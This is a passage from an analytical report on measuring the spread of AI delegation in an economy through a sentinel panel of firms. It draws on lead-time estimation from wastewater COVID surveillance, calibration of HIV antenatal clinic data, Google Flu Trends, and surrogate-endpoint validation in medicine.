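Replacements can still move the average. Suppose three of 30 equally weighted firms, all with delegation rates of zero, close and are replaced by three start-ups with rates of 80 percent. The sector's rate rises by 8 points even though no firm has changed how it makes decisions. That rise is misleading if the three start-ups are unusual, rather than a sign that start-ups are taking over that much of the sector's business. The panel's operators should therefore publish the change among continuing firms alongside the total change. When a firm leaves by choice, they could also keep measuring it for a few months after its replacement joins, if it agrees.

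## Estimating the lead time

To measure the early sectors' lead time, a panel's operators must first choose an event that can happen both in those sectors and in the whole economy. If the event is reaching a delegation rate of 30 percent, and the early sectors reach it in March 2028 and the whole economy in March 2030, the lead time is two years. The same data may give a different lead time for another event, such as reaching a rate of 10 percent.

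A government can't use all of that time. Suppose auditors visit every three months, and so may measure the 30 percent up to three months late. They then need four months to check the logs and publish, and the government needs a year to pass a rule. In the worst case, that leaves firms five months of the two years to comply. If the lead time were one year, the rule would come seven months too late. So a panel with fast auditors could give more usable warning than one with slow auditors and a longer lead time.

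### Shifting one curve against another

Researchers have tried to measure the lead time that testing wastewater for SARS-CoV-2 gives over reported COVID-19 cases. Many infected people pass the virus in their stool before they feel ill, so its concentration in sewage might rise before case counts do.

The usual method is cross-correlation. Researchers shift the case curve by one day, then two days and so on, calculate its correlation with the wastewater curve each time, and take the shift with the highest correlation as the lead time. Another method compares the dates on which the two curves reach a point such as a threshold or a peak. The methods can disagree on the same data. In *Wastewater Respiratory Virus Surveillance in Remote Community, Alaska, USA, 2022–2024*, the curves matched best with a shift of one day, but the wastewater peak in early 2024 came eight days after the peak in clinical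 cases.

Peak dates are also imprecise when the data are noisy. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* reports that wastewater led cases by an average of 5.2 days and hospital admissions by 4.25 days. People usually test positive before they go to hospital, so the lead over admissions should be longer. Nobody can recognise a peak until the curve has started to fall, so peaks are a poor basis for a warning.

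Smoothing can lengthen a lead artificially. Laboratories report fewer cases at weekends, so researchers often replace each day's count with the average of that day and the previous six. This average is centered three days earlier, so it shifts the case curve about three days later. If the researchers leave the wastewater curve unsmoothed, its lead grows by about three days. They can avoid this by averaging three days on either side, but then they need the next three days' counts to calculate each value.

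*Making Waves* (Olesen, Imakaev and Duvallet, 2021) uses data from Boston to show that the best shift depends on the smoothing, the type of correlation and the season. It adds that many shifts fit almost equally well, so the single best one may mean little. All three authors worked for Biobot Analytics, a wastewater-testing company that uses lead time as a selling point, which makes their caution about it more persuasive.

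Choosing the lead time in hindsight adds to the problem. Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2*, compared five and a half years of wastewater data from Montpellier, France, with 15 health indicators. For each indicator and period, they tried every shift from wastewater leading by 30 days to wastewater trailing by 15, and kept the best. About 27 percent of the best shifts were not statistically significant. The significant leads ranged from 2.5 to 30 days, so the longest was at the edge of the search range. Wastewater led in 83 percent of the significant shifts, but choosing shifts at random would have put it ahead 65 percent of the time, because it led in 30 of the 46 shifts they tried.

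They also had only one or two samples a week and estimated the values for the other days by drawing a smooth curve through the measurements, so the value for a Tuesday could depend on a sample from the following Monday. Liabeuf and colleagues acknowledge that finding an earlier rise in old data is different from forecasting. A stricter test would fix the shift using past waves, forecast the next wave with only the data available at the time, and check whether the forecast is more accurate than one made from case counts alone.

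### A lead over what, and when?

Much of a measured lead can come from delays in the comparison series. Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*, sampled sewage sludge daily in New Haven, Connecticut, for about ten weeks in the spring of 2020. Virus levels in the sludge were 6 to 8 days ahead of positive tests dated by public report, but only 0 to 2 days ahead of the same tests dated by swab. They concluded that sludge was not a leading indicator of test results dated by swab. Virus levels were 1 to 4 days ahead of hospital admissions.

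Most of the week's lead came from slow reporting of test results. The lead was still useful to a health department that had to wait for those results, but only if a laboratory analysed and reported each sludge sample on the day it was collected. Peccia and colleagues instead froze their samples before analysing them.

Lead times in other cities vary widely. Javanmardi, Neusser and colleagues (2026), in *When Testing Went Quiet, the Sewers Kept Talking*, followed Munich for five years and found no consistent lead, although weekly data could easily miss a lead of a few days. The table gives their result with several others. Olesen and colleagues compiled the figures for 2020 and early 2021 from earlier studies.

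| Place | Period | Lead over cases or positive tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | June–August 2020 | 2 days | Olesen and colleagues |
| Bozeman, Montana | March–June 2020 | 2 days in mid-March, 4 in May | Olesen and colleagues |
| Twelve treatment plants in Wisconsin | August 2020–January 2021 | 0 to 6 days, depending on the plant | Olesen and colleagues |
| Greater Boston | January–May 2020 | 4 days at the best fit, with a range of 4 to 10 | Olesen and colleagues |
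| Paris | March 2020 | 8 days, judged by eye | Olesen and colleagues |
| Gandhinagar, India | August–September 2020 | 14 days, judged by eye | Olesen and colleagues |
| Montpellier | July 2020–November 2025 | 10 days on average, give or take 7 | Liabeuf and colleagues |
| Munich | April 2020–April 2025 | None that was consistent | Javanmardi and colleagues |

The lead changed during the pandemic, even within one place. *Wastewater-based Epidemiology for COVID-19 Surveillance and Beyond*, a survey of the research, notes that it shrank as countries tested more people and reported results faster. Olesen and colleagues point out that if everyone took a test every day, wastewater would have almost no lead. The survey adds that wastewater can fall behind cases when an epidemic declines, because people keep shedding the virus long after infection.

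Cuts in testing distorted the comparison in another way. When the Omicron variant spread through Canada, many authorities limited laboratory tests to people at high risk. Reported cases then seemed to peak at about the date of the restriction, while the virus in wastewater stayed high or kept rising, according to *Coupling wastewater-based epidemiological surveillance and modelling of SARS-COV-2/COVID-19*. This made wastewater appear to lag behind reported cases. In Munich, the amount of virus in wastewater per reported case rose markedly after mandatory testing ended in March 2023, probably because more infections were going unreported.

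The lead time also depends on the variant. Omicron made people ill sooner after infection than earlier variants did, which left less time for sewage testing to give a warning. *Targeting a free viral fraction enhances the early alert potential*, which covers the change from Delta to Omicron, cautions that its lead times don't apply to past or future variants.

The choice of comparison series can matter as much as any of this. In Ohio in the winter of 2023–24, wastewater data matched COVID-19 cases better when researchers shifted the cases by two weeks, with a correlation of 0.96 instead of 0.88, but matched positive tests best with no shift. *Identification of Statewide Hotspots for Respiratory Disease Targets Using Wastewater Monitoring Data* explains that the case figures included suspected cases and covered only the monitored areas, while the tests came from participating laboratories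 across the state. Christakis and Fowler likewise found a much longer lead for the friends of Harvard students when they used medical diagnoses of flu than when they used the students' own reports.

A lead time for delegation would therefore need a stated period and comparison series. Suppose a panel publishes its readings within a month, while the only economy-wide figure comes from annual company reports that arrive 14 months after some of the changes they describe. The panel could then appear to lead by about a year even if its firms and all others started delegating on the same day. Operators should date each change by when firms made it and report the publication delay separately.

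Olesen and colleagues suspect that wastewater monitoring is mainly valuable as an independent check on case counts, with a few days' notice as a bonus. If cases rise while the virus level in sewage stays flat, for example, the rise may only reflect more testing. A panel with no measurable lead could similarly show whether a jump in a survey of firms was real.

### Lead time from two delegation rates

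The panel's operators won't have two complete curves to compare when they first need a lead time. They could make a rough estimate from a single pair of delegation rates if they assume a shape for the curves. A common assumption for new technology is the logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling.

The curve is easiest to handle through odds. If p is the delegation rate, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a rate of 20 percent has odds of 0.25. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line:

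ln(p / (1 − p)) = r(t − m)

Here t is time in years, m is the date on which the rate reaches 50 percent, and r is the growth rate. If the sentinel sectors and the economy have the same r, their lines are parallel, and the time between them is

L = ln(odds ratio) / r,

where the odds ratio is the sentinels' odds divided by the economy's.

Suppose the delegation rate is 40 percent in the sentinel sectors and 20 percent in the economy. The odds are 0.667 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 2.67 and its logarithm is 0.98. The lead is about two years if r is 0.5 a year and about one year if r is 1, so the same gap gives less warning when delegation spreads faster.

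The estimate is very sensitive to r. Suppose the sentinels' measured rate rises from 30 to 40 percent in a year, which gives an r of 0.44 and a lead of 2.2 years. If each reading could be wrong by 3 points, the true rise might be from 33 to 37 percent, which gives a lead of 4.9 years, or from 27 to 43 percent, which gives 1.5 years. Several years of readings would narrow this range, but by then much of the lead might have passed. The calculation also needs the economy's own rate, which the panel alone can't supply.

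### When the formula fails

The economy may have a lower ceiling than the sentinels. If the law requires a person to make half of all decisions, for example, the economy's rate can never exceed 50 percent, while the sentinels' can reach 100. At 20 percent, the economy is already 40 percent of the way to its ceiling, the same share as the sentinels. With r at 0.5, the formula predicts that the economy will reach 40 percent in two years, but it would actually take 3.6 years, and it would never reach 60 percent. Such a ceiling can't be detected from early data, because all logistic curves grow almost exponentially while they are far below their ceilings.

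The sentinels and the economy may also grow at different rates. The time the economy needs to go from 20 to 40 percent depends on its own r, but operators may know only the sentinels' r because they measure those sectors more often. If the sentinels grow at 1 a year and the economy at 0.5, using the sentinels' rate gives a lead of one year instead of the correct two. This error at least makes the government act too soon. If the economy grows faster than the sentinels, the government acts too late.

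A more serious failure occurs when one model release affects all sectors at once. Suppose a new, more reliable model raises the rate from 40 to 60 percent in the sentinels and from 20 to 40 percent in the economy within a month. The formula had predicted that the economy would take two years to reach 40 percent. Applied to the new rates, it still gives a lead of 1.6 years, although the panel gave no warning of the jump. Strong shared exposure makes this failure more likely, because sectors that use the same models can all respond on the same day. The panel therefore needs sectors that share a cause but respond to it at different speeds.

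### An event that may happen only once

Influenza returns every winter, so epidemiologists can measure a sentinel's lead repeatedly. If they have 20 past leads and nothing important has changed, the chance that the next one falls outside the range of those 20 is 2 in 21, or about 10 percent. With five past leads, the chance is one in three. There are no past leads for the spread of AI delegation through an economy, and the first measurement would be complete only after the event people wanted to anticipate.

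Forecasters of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, have a similar problem. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field has no resolved forecasts to check its methods against. They recommend following several indicators in real time, since yearly assessments would be too slow if AI changes the economy within a few years. More frequent readings would shorten the delay before a warning, but they would still be evidence about only one transition.

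*Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (Cao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports that discussion of language models in the news and on Reddit ran one to seven months ahead of changes in American job postings, hiring and other employment measures. Its formal analysis covers June 2022 to June 2024. ChatGPT came out during that period, so the data contain one large surge of interest in AI, and any change in employment over the following months could look like a response to it. Thirteen occupational groups, two sources of discussion, four employment measures and seven monthly lags also allow more than 700 combinations, enough for some to match by chance. The result is a reasonable hypothesis to test on later years, but weak evidence that the same lead will recur. It also concerns employment rather than delegation.

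Earlier technologies are one substitute for repetition. Researchers could study how credit scoring or automated trading spread, and check whether some kinds of firm regularly went first and whether others followed within months or decades. The logistic formula suggests a way to adjust for speed. If an earlier technology spread at an r of 0.2 with a lead of eight years, its odds ratio was about 5, and the same odds ratio would give a lead of two years at an r of 0.8. But the odds ratio between early and late sectors may not carry over to AI, because each of those technologies automated a narrow kind of decision, while one AI model can be used in many sectors. History could support a rough range of leads and a guess about which sectors go first, but probably not a specific date.

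Other countries would provide evidence about AI itself. If lending led the rest of the economy by two years in the first country to delegate widely, and then in two more, a fourth could plan around that figure with some confidence. This works only if countries delegate at different times. The same models often become available in many countries within days, so five countries might record the same jump in the same month, which would be little more than one observation. Differences in law would make the comparison more informative, for example if hospitals followed lenders in delegating only where doctors weren't personally liable for the software's mistakes.

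Tracking individual tasks would give the most repeated measurements of the lead time. Approving refunds, paying invoices and ordering stock may each pass to AI at a different time, and investigators could record when delegation of each task reached 30 percent in the early sectors and in the others. Dozens of tasks might provide usable lead times within a few years.

Averaging only the tasks that have already spread can understate the lead time. Suppose 20 tasks reach 30 percent in the early sectors in 2027, and by 2030 eight of them have reached it elsewhere, after an average of two years. Reporting a two-year lead would ignore the other 12, which may follow after ten years or never. Reporting that 40 percent of the tasks spread within three years, and updating the figure as more do, would be more accurate. The tasks that spread first are probably the easy ones, so their leads could support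 a forecast for similar office work but not for discharging patients or placing pupils in classes.

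## Calibrating the panel to the whole economy

A panel that deliberately includes early-adopting sectors will usually show a higher delegation rate than the economy as a whole. Analysts can correct for this if they know the size of the gap and it stays the same. For example, if the panel's rate is always twice the economy's, they can halve it. Calibration means finding this correction by comparing the panel with independent measurements of the whole economy, then checking that the correction still holds. HIV researchers have calibrated data from clinics for pregnant women in the same way.

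### Correcting the antenatal clinics

Antenatal clinics make it easy to track HIV because pregnant women already visit them. Every year or two, health authorities test anonymous blood samples from women at selected clinics, and by 2006 more than 600 sites in sub-Saharan Africa took part regularly. UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, used the results to estimate the share of all adults with the virus. But the samples exclude men, and remote areas have few clinics. Since 2000 many countries have also tested random samples of adults in household surveys, which represent the population better but cost too much to repeat often.

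Gouws, Mishra and Fowler (2008), in *Comparison of adult HIV prevalence from national population-based surveys and antenatal clinic*, compared the two sources in 26 countries, 24 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. For each country, they fitted a curve to the clinic results over time and divided the household survey's figure by the curve's value for the survey year. The median ratio was 0.82 in urban areas and 0.81 in rural ones, so the clinic figures typically had to come down by about a fifth to match the surveys.

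If a country had a household survey, UNAIDS shifted the clinic curve to match the survey in that year, which kept the clinics' trend but used the survey's level. If a country had no survey, UNAIDS lowered the curve by about 20 percent. With these corrections and newer data, it revised its estimate of adult HIV prevalence in sub-Saharan Africa in 2005 from 6.1 percent to 5.4 percent.

The average hides large differences between regions:

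| Region | Median ratio of survey to clinics, urban | Rural |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| East Africa | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| West and Central Africa | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Caribbean (two countries, one with rural data) | 0.45 | 0.87 |

Multiplying by 0.82 brings 19 of the 26 urban figures closer to the survey and moves the other seven further away. The 0.82 comes from those same countries, so it might be less accurate in a new one. In the rural Central African Republic, where clinic data were sparse, the clinic figure was 15.4 percent against the survey's 4.7, and the correction lowers it only to about 13. In rural Uganda the clinic figure was already too low, at 4.3 percent against 5.7, and the correction lowers it further to 3.5.

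Much of the gap came from the clinics' locations. *Comparison of HIV prevalence estimates from antenatal care surveillance and population-based surveys* (Montana, Mishra and Hong, 2008) found that, in five countries, HIV prevalence among survey respondents living within 15 kilometres of a clinic was similar to the prevalence recorded at the clinics. Analysts could run the same check on a delegation panel by comparing its lenders with a random sample of lenders. If the two match, the panel measures lending properly and only the mix of sectors needs correcting.

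### A bias that changes over time

A correction can also go out of date. *Recent HIV prevalence trends among pregnant women and all women* (Eaton, Rehle and colleagues, 2014) compared the two groups using repeated household surveys from 13 African countries, which removes the effect of clinic location. Between 2003–08 and 2009–12, prevalence fell from 6.5 to 5.3 percent among pregnant women but hardly changed among all women, from 8.4 to 8.3 percent. Applying the ratio from the first period (8.4/6.5) to pregnant women in the second would have given an estimate of 6.8 percent for all women, falsely indicating a substantial decline.

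The surveys included few pregnant women, so this difference in trends could be due to chance. Age is another plausible explanation, because infection had become less common among women under 25 and more common among those over 35, who have fewer babies and so seldom appear in a sample of pregnant women.

The bias may also depend on how fast the epidemic is spreading. Johnson, Kubjane and Eaton simulated HIV and childbearing in South Africa in *Challenges in estimating HIV prevalence trends and geographical variation in HIV prevalence* (2020). Unprotected sex can lead to both infection and pregnancy, so recently infected women are over-represented among pregnant women. They also make up a larger share of all infected women when the virus is spreading fast. A model that assumed a constant bias, without adjusting for age, overestimated how common HIV was early in the epidemic.

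A delegation panel would have a similar problem. If its early sectors are two years ahead of the economy, the gap between them equals two years of growth in delegation. The gap widens when delegation speeds up and closes when delegation levels off, even if the lead stays at two years.

### Weighting the panel

The simplest correction is to weight each group in the panel by its share of the decisions. In the panel of 30 lenders described earlier, the five largest make 60 percent of the country's loan decisions. If those five delegate 50 percent of their decisions and the 25 smaller lenders delegate 10 percent, the plain average across the 30 firms is 17 percent, but the weighted rate is 34 percent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10).

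Weighting works only if the panel's members resemble the others in their group. Eaton and colleagues reweighted pregnant women to match the ages of all women. In the first period, this lowered the estimated HIV prevalence from 6.5 to 5.5 percent, further from the true 8.4 percent. The reweighting gave more weight to pregnant women over 35, whose prevalence was about half that of women the same age who were not pregnant, because HIV reduces fertility. Similarly, a small lender that agrees to let auditors in may delegate less than other small lenders, and giving it more weight would then add to the error.

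Small groups can also make a correction inaccurate. *Comparison of programmatic data from antenatal clinics with population-based HIV prevalence estimates* (Ambia, Romero-Prieto and colleagues, 2023) found that HIV prevalence in western Kenya in 2018 was 18.0 percent among women at the clinics and 18.4 percent among women in general. The figures matched closely because two large errors cancelled out. The clinic women were younger, which lowered their figure by 12.5 points, but they had more HIV than other women of the same age, which raised it by 12.2. Correcting only for age would have given about 31 percent. Almost 8 points of the resulting error would have come from 24 clinic women in their forties, 12 of whom had HIV, because women in their forties made up nearly a third of the general sample.

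### Linking the panel to a benchmark

Weighting also can't correct for sectors the panel leaves out. For those, analysts need an occasional measurement of the whole economy as a benchmark, and a formula that links it to the panel.

The choice of formula matters more as delegation grows. Suppose the panel is at 40 percent when a benchmark puts the economy at 20 percent. A ratio link halves every later panel reading, so a reading of 80 percent gives 40 percent for the economy. An odds link keeps the economy's odds at 0.375 times the panel's (0.25/0.667), so the same reading gives 60 percent. Both links fit the first benchmark, and only a second benchmark at a higher level could show which is closer. Unlike a ratio link, an odds link never gives a rate above 100 percent. Gouws and colleagues used a similar scale, the probit, for the correction that UNAIDS adopted.

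Some sectors may have no benchmark. For countries without surveys, *Global, regional, and national incidence, prevalence, and mortality of HIV, 1980–2017* estimates a typical correction for each region, with a range around it. Analysts could likewise use banking's correction for insurance, but they would have little basis for borrowing one for schools.

With many firms and repeated readings, the link becomes a statistical model. Eaton and Bao (2017), in *Accounting for nonsampling error in estimates of HIV epidemic trends*, describe one for clinics that would also suit firms:

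g(Sᵢₜ) = g(Wₜ) + a + bᵢ + error

Here Sᵢₜ is the reading at site i in year t, Wₜ is the rate in the whole population, and g converts percentages to the probit scale. The term a is the bias that all sites share, and bᵢ is the lasting difference between site i and the others. Repeated readings are enough to estimate bᵢ, but estimating a requires a benchmark.

The model's error term originally covered only the chance variation due to the number of women tested. Eaton and Bao found that its 95 percent intervals contained just 69 percent of the clinic results they had held back for testing. The intervals left out year-to-year changes in laboratories, sampling procedures and the women attending. Allowing for extra error raised coverage to about 90 percent. It also stopped readings from many clinics from outweighing the better household surveys. A panel with quarterly data from 300 firms could easily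 outweigh a benchmark taken every two years in the same way.

### Letting the uncertainty grow

An old benchmark deserves less trust than a new one, and the published interval should show this. One way is to assume that the ratio between the economy and the panel drifts by a random amount each year. If s is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm at the benchmark, and v is its typical yearly drift, the standard error after t years is

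√(s² + tv²).

In this invented example, the panel reads 40 percent and the ratio is 0.5, so the estimate of D, the economy-wide delegation rate, is 20 percent. The initial standard error is 0.10 and the yearly drift is 0.15.

| Age of the benchmark | 95 percent interval for D |
|---|---|
| New | 16 to 24% |
| 1 year | 14 to 28% |
| 4 years | 11 to 37% |

After four years, the panel can hardly distinguish an economy that delegates a tenth of its decisions from one that delegates a third. Estimating v requires comparing successive benchmarks, so its value would be a guess for the first few years.

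### A fixed ratio in the Census figures

The Census Bureau's data on AI adoption show how suddenly the ratio between two sectors' rates can change. The increases that Allen reports imply adoption rates in September 2025 of about 4.7 percent in manufacturing and 22.6 percent in professional services, a ratio of 4.8. After the Bureau broadened its question in November, the rates were about 12.2 and 33.2 percent, a ratio of 2.7. Analysts who still estimated manufacturing adoption by dividing the professional services rate by 4.8 would have put it at 6.9 percent, little more than half the measured rate.

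Most of that change came from the new wording. A different formula would not have solved the problem, since subtracting the old gap of 17.9 points would have given 15.3 percent for manufacturing, which is too high. If the Bureau had asked both the old and new questions for a while, analysts could have refitted the ratio.

A fixed ratio can also mislead when the question stays the same. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found no significant change in AI use in information or finance, two of the leading sectors, but found a rise among firms with at least 20 employees. A panel of information and finance companies would have shown no clear change, so an estimate for the whole economy based on a fixed ratio would have stayed flat.

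The sector figures are too noisy to show that the leaders had really stalled, but businesses' expectations suggest that other sectors were catching up. In November 2025, according to Goldschlag, businesses in finance and professional services expected adoption to rise by about 3 percentage points in six months, while those in manufacturing, wholesale trade and education expected 5 or 6. The expected national rise was about 4 points, but a ratio fitted that month would have turned the leaders' 3 points into a national rise of less than 2. If leaders slow down first, a fixed ratio will underestimate D more each year, so analysts should let the ratio follow a trend once they have enough benchmarks to estimate one.

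### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends is a well-known example of a proxy that drifted from its benchmark. It used the frequency of certain searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measured that share through its sentinel doctors but published it a week or two later.

Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google revised the model that year but not again until August 2013. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to Vice's *Google's Flu Tracking Flub Proves We Don't Need Big Data for Everything*. In the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figure and put the peak three weeks late. Google closed the service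 in 2015.

Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, calculated the system's mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from the CDC's final figures. It was 5.85 in 2012–13 and between 0.27 and 0.55 in the five other seasons they studied. The typical error was therefore about 2.4 percentage points of doctor visits in 2012–13 and 0.5 to 0.7 points in the other seasons.

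Regular recalibration would have prevented much of this. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, argue that Google could have largely repaired its estimates by combining them with the CDC's slightly older data and continually refitting the model. Kandula and Shaman tested a correction that used both sources' figures from the preceding weeks. It cut the mean squared error by 44 percent in ordinary seasons and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected error for 2012–13 would still have been about 1.2, more than twice the uncorrected error for the next-worst season.

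They conclude that the service's bad reputation is largely undeserved, since the corrected estimates also improved forecasts of the following weeks. This seems fair for flu, where the CDC supplied a new benchmark every week. If a delegation panel had a benchmark only every two years, its estimates could be off by a factor of two for most of that time before anyone noticed.

### The benchmark that delegation lacks

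Nobody has measured D, so no benchmark yet exists for calibrating a panel. A suitable benchmark survey would draw firms and public bodies at random from every sector, including sectors outside the panel, and would include all the very large ones. Auditors would sample decisions in each and apply the same case definition as the panel. They would also audit some of the panel's firms, so that a difference between the two auditing teams isn't mistaken for a difference between the panel and the economy.

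The survey would not need to be very large. If firms' delegation rates typically differ from the average by 35 points, a random sample of 1,000 firms would estimate D to within about 2 points, or 3 if unequal weights halve the effective sample size. If the 1,000 firms together spent as much time on the survey as businesses spent on the Census Bureau's last AI supplement, each firm could spend 17.5 hours on it.

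A cheaper design would combine a short questionnaire for many firms with audits of a few. Suppose the questionnaire gives a delegation rate of 20 percent across all the firms that answer it. Among the firms that are also audited, the questionnaire gives 18 percent and the audits find 27 percent, so managers are reporting only two-thirds of actual delegation. Dividing 20 percent by two-thirds gives an estimate of 30 percent for the economy. Auditing a different group of firms each quarter would keep the correction up to date.

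Refusals would be a weakness, as they are in household surveys. In Malawi's Lilongwe district, only 38 percent of people took part in the HIV survey, and researchers had to adjust its results. If 30 percent of firms refuse an audit and the rest delegate 20 percent of their decisions, D depends on the firms that refused. It is 20 percent if they delegate at the same rate and 26 percent if they delegate at twice that rate.

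### Scoring the forecasts

Once benchmarks exist, the panel's operators can publish a forecast of the next one and compare it with the result. The forecast should be a range with a stated probability, such as a 90 percent chance that the next benchmark will put D between 18 and 26 percent. The range has to allow for sampling error in the benchmark as well as errors in the panel. Operators have to publish the forecast before the auditors finish, because a correction chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result.

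Forecasts are calibrated if results fall inside the 90 percent ranges about 90 percent of the time. But someone could achieve this with ranges so wide that they are useless, so a score should also reward narrow ones. For a 90 percent range, a common score is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. This invented example compares two forecasts:

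| Forecast for D | Score if the benchmark finds 24% | Score if it finds 29% |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 26% | 8 | 68 |
| 10 to 40% | 30 | 30 |

The narrow forecast scores better if it is right and much worse if it misses by 3 points. Operators should use the same method to score a simple alternative forecast, such as the last benchmark plus its recent trend.

One benchmark every two years would test the forecasts only five times in a decade. Separate forecasts for each sector would provide more tests, but even 20 are a weak check. If the forecast ranges contained the result only 70 percent of the time, about as poor as the clinic model's coverage before its correction, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance that at least 17 of 20 did. That calculation assumes independent errors, but one unexpected model release could push ten sectors out of their ranges in the same year. The ranges might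 therefore be far too narrow even if the panel has a good record over a few quiet years.

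## Validating the signal as medicine validates surrogate endpoints

A panel that forecasts the economy's delegation rate well could still mislead a government about whether its policies work. Medical researchers have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, the quick measurements that clinical trials use in place of the outcome that matters to patients. For example, a trial of a heart drug might count irregular heartbeats over a few weeks, because comparing deaths would take much longer.

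### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats. Doctors knew that patients with many extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death, and they had a plausible reason to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains, extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes.

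The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began testing this idea in 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the trial's patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

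After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports. Arrhythmia caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo, so the drugs increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a second trial, which tested another drug, also stopped early because more patients died on it.

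The extra beats could still help a doctor decide which patients to watch most closely. But a marker can predict an outcome and still not show how a treatment affects it. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, give several reasons. The marker and the outcome may only share a cause, such as a damaged heart. The marker may lie on just one of several routes to the outcome. Or the treatment may also affect the outcome in another way, as these drugs apparently did by causing fatal arrhythmias.

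### Testing a surrogate within one trial

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate. He wanted a trial that finds no effect on the surrogate to be valid evidence of no effect on the true outcome. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. His main criterion is that, once S is known, Z gives no further information about T:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

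If extra beats met this criterion, patients with the same number of extra beats would have the same risk of death whether or not they took the drug. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to change the average outcome.

Researchers often use four checks to validate a surrogate endpoint. The treatment must significantly improve the outcome, it must significantly improve the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* applies these checks to a multiple sclerosis drug.

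The criterion is hard to meet because it fails if the treatment affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it a very high and probably unrealistic standard. The last of the four checks, however, can be too easy to pass, since a small trial may find no significant remaining effect only because it has too few patients. The checks also exclude trials in which the treatment failed to improve the outcome, although such trials can reveal a bad surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for medical authors, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

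A later method asks how much of the effect the surrogate captures. If β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate, the proportion of the effect explained is

PE = 1 − βₛ/β.

If a drug prevents ten deaths per thousand patients, and adjusting for the surrogate reduces the estimated effect to four, the surrogate explains 60 percent of the effect.

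PE can be below 0 or above 100 percent, even though it is called a proportion. Suppose a drug prevents ten deaths through the surrogate and causes five by another route. It prevents five deaths on balance, but after adjustment for the surrogate its effect is five extra deaths, so PE is 200 percent. PE is also very imprecise when β is uncertain. If the drug might prevent anywhere from 2 to 18 deaths, and the adjusted effect is known to be 4 deaths prevented, PE could be anywhere from −100 to 78 percent.

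The adjustment can also undo the benefit of randomisation. A patient who has few extra beats because of a drug may have a more damaged heart than a patient who has few without the drug, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the drug's effect. *Statistical evaluation of surrogate endpoints* (Ensor, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes how Prentice's criteria and PE led statisticians to develop several other methods, including ones that combine many trials.

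### Comparing many trials

In 2000, Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues separated two questions that a single correlation mixes together. Individual-level R² measures how well the surrogate predicts the outcome among patients, after accounting for their treatment. Trial-level R² measures how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. To calculate it, researchers plot the two effects for each trial, fit a straight line, and find the share of the variation in the outcome effects that the line explains. In trials of ten heart drugs that suppress extra beats to different degrees, trial-level R² would be high if the drugs that suppressed the most beats also prevented the most deaths. It could be close to zero even if extra beats predicted very accurately which patients in each trial would die.

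Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses new treatments, considers the evidence for a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95 percent interval for R² is at least 0.72. Weir and Taylor knew of no other such agency that discussed a numerical cut-off.

R² is hard to use for a decision about one new drug. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a guide to statistical software, describes objections by Gail and colleagues. R² never reaches 1 in practice, and it is unclear what lower value is enough. A prediction based on the surrogate also stays uncertain however many patients the new trial has, whereas a trial that measures the outcome directly can be as precise as its budget allows.

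A more practical measure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can conclude that the treatment also affects the outcome. They calculate it by drawing a 95 percent prediction interval around the fitted line and finding the point where the interval no longer includes zero. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, German assessors may accept a result that passes this threshold even if the surrogate isn't otherwise validated.

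All these methods are meant to guard against the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse. Fluoride, for instance, increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but increased fractures, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* notes.

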